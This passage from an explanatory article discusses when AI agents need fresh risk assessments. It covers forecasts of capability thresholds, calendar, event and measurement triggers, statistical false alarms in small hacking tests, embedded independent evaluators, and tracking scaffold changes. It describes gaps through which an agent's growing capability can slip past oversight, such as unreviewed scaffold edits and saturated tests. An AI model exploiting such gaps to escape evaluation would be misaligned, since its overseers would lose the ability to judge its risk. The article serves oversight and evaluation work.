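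But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic withheld its predictions for future models, saying the details could help competitors. A company that faced costly duties at a threshold would also have a reason to predict slower progress. As a safeguard, companies could give dated forecasts to an independent evaluator, who could later compare them with the results.

Anthropic's policy also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The day before the filing, the company said it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it. Under the policy's wording, a threshold met through expectations about future models might not yet make the review compulsory. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

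Expectations can play a smaller part in ordinary assessments too. For its February 2026 report, Anthropic asked employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold or tools. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that one respondent never directly put the chance below 50%. Such a survey covers future scaffolds, which a test of today's agent can't, but it relies on the respondents' guesses.

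### Calendar, event and measurement triggers

Assessments on fixed dates don't depend on anyone noticing a change first. They also catch the combined effect of many small changes and of methods that outsiders publish. But the interval between them stays the same even if progress accelerates. A rigid deadline can also lead to hurried tests, as Anthropic found in 2024.

An event trigger, such as a rule that requires a review before anyone connects a new tool, starts an assessment before the change can do harm. But someone has to recognise the event and report it, and the bank's engineers may know only about the tools they connected themselves.

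Measuring capabilities comes closest to showing how much more an agent can do, which is what matters. To save effort, Anthropic's earlier policy called for quick tests first and comprehensive ones only if necessary. The quick tests have to include the new scaffold, or they won't measure what it adds. They also stop being useful once models score near the maximum. METR found that Anthropic's models had already reached this point on most of the company's tests of autonomy.

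Small tests can also give false alarms. Suppose the bank's agent has a 38% chance of solving each of 100 hacking exercises, independently of the others. If the bank runs the test twice without changing the agent, the second score will be at least five points higher about a quarter of the time. A rule that required a full assessment after a five-point rise would therefore often trigger one by chance. If the bank ran every exercise 16 times before and after each change, a rise that large would happen by chance only about once in 500 comparisons.

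Independent evaluators could also work inside the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include evaluators with access similar to an employee's, alongside required risk assessments, testing and audits. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. These evaluators could notice a powerful new internal scaffold before the next scheduled report. But they couldn't see most of the tools that customers connect, and they would need the authority to act on what they found.

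### Tracking scaffold changes

The case for tracking scaffolds holds whether or not the frozen-weights argument is right about how far a fixed model can improve. Two additions to the scaffold made Li and colleagues' office agents both useful and dangerous, but a reviewer who looked only for new weights would have seen no change.

The main argument against a full assessment after every change is that teams edit prompts and tools constantly, and assessing each edit would cost more than most edits are worth.

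An operator can decide how to assess an edit by what it affects. If the edit adds a kind of action, widens a permission or gives an existing action a new effect, the operator should assess it before using it, however small it is. If the edit only changes how the agent chooses among actions behind a sound gate, the operator needs to confirm that the gate still works. Where safety depends on the agent being unable to do something, each new scaffold needs a quick capability test, followed by a full assessment if the score rises by more than chance would explain.

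The operator would also review the system on a schedule, to look for unrecorded changes and to repeat the tests with newly published methods. To do this, the operator needs a dated record of the model version, scaffold, tools, permissions and computing budget covered by each approval. Developers could help by announcing model replacements in advance and keeping the old version available while customers run their tests.
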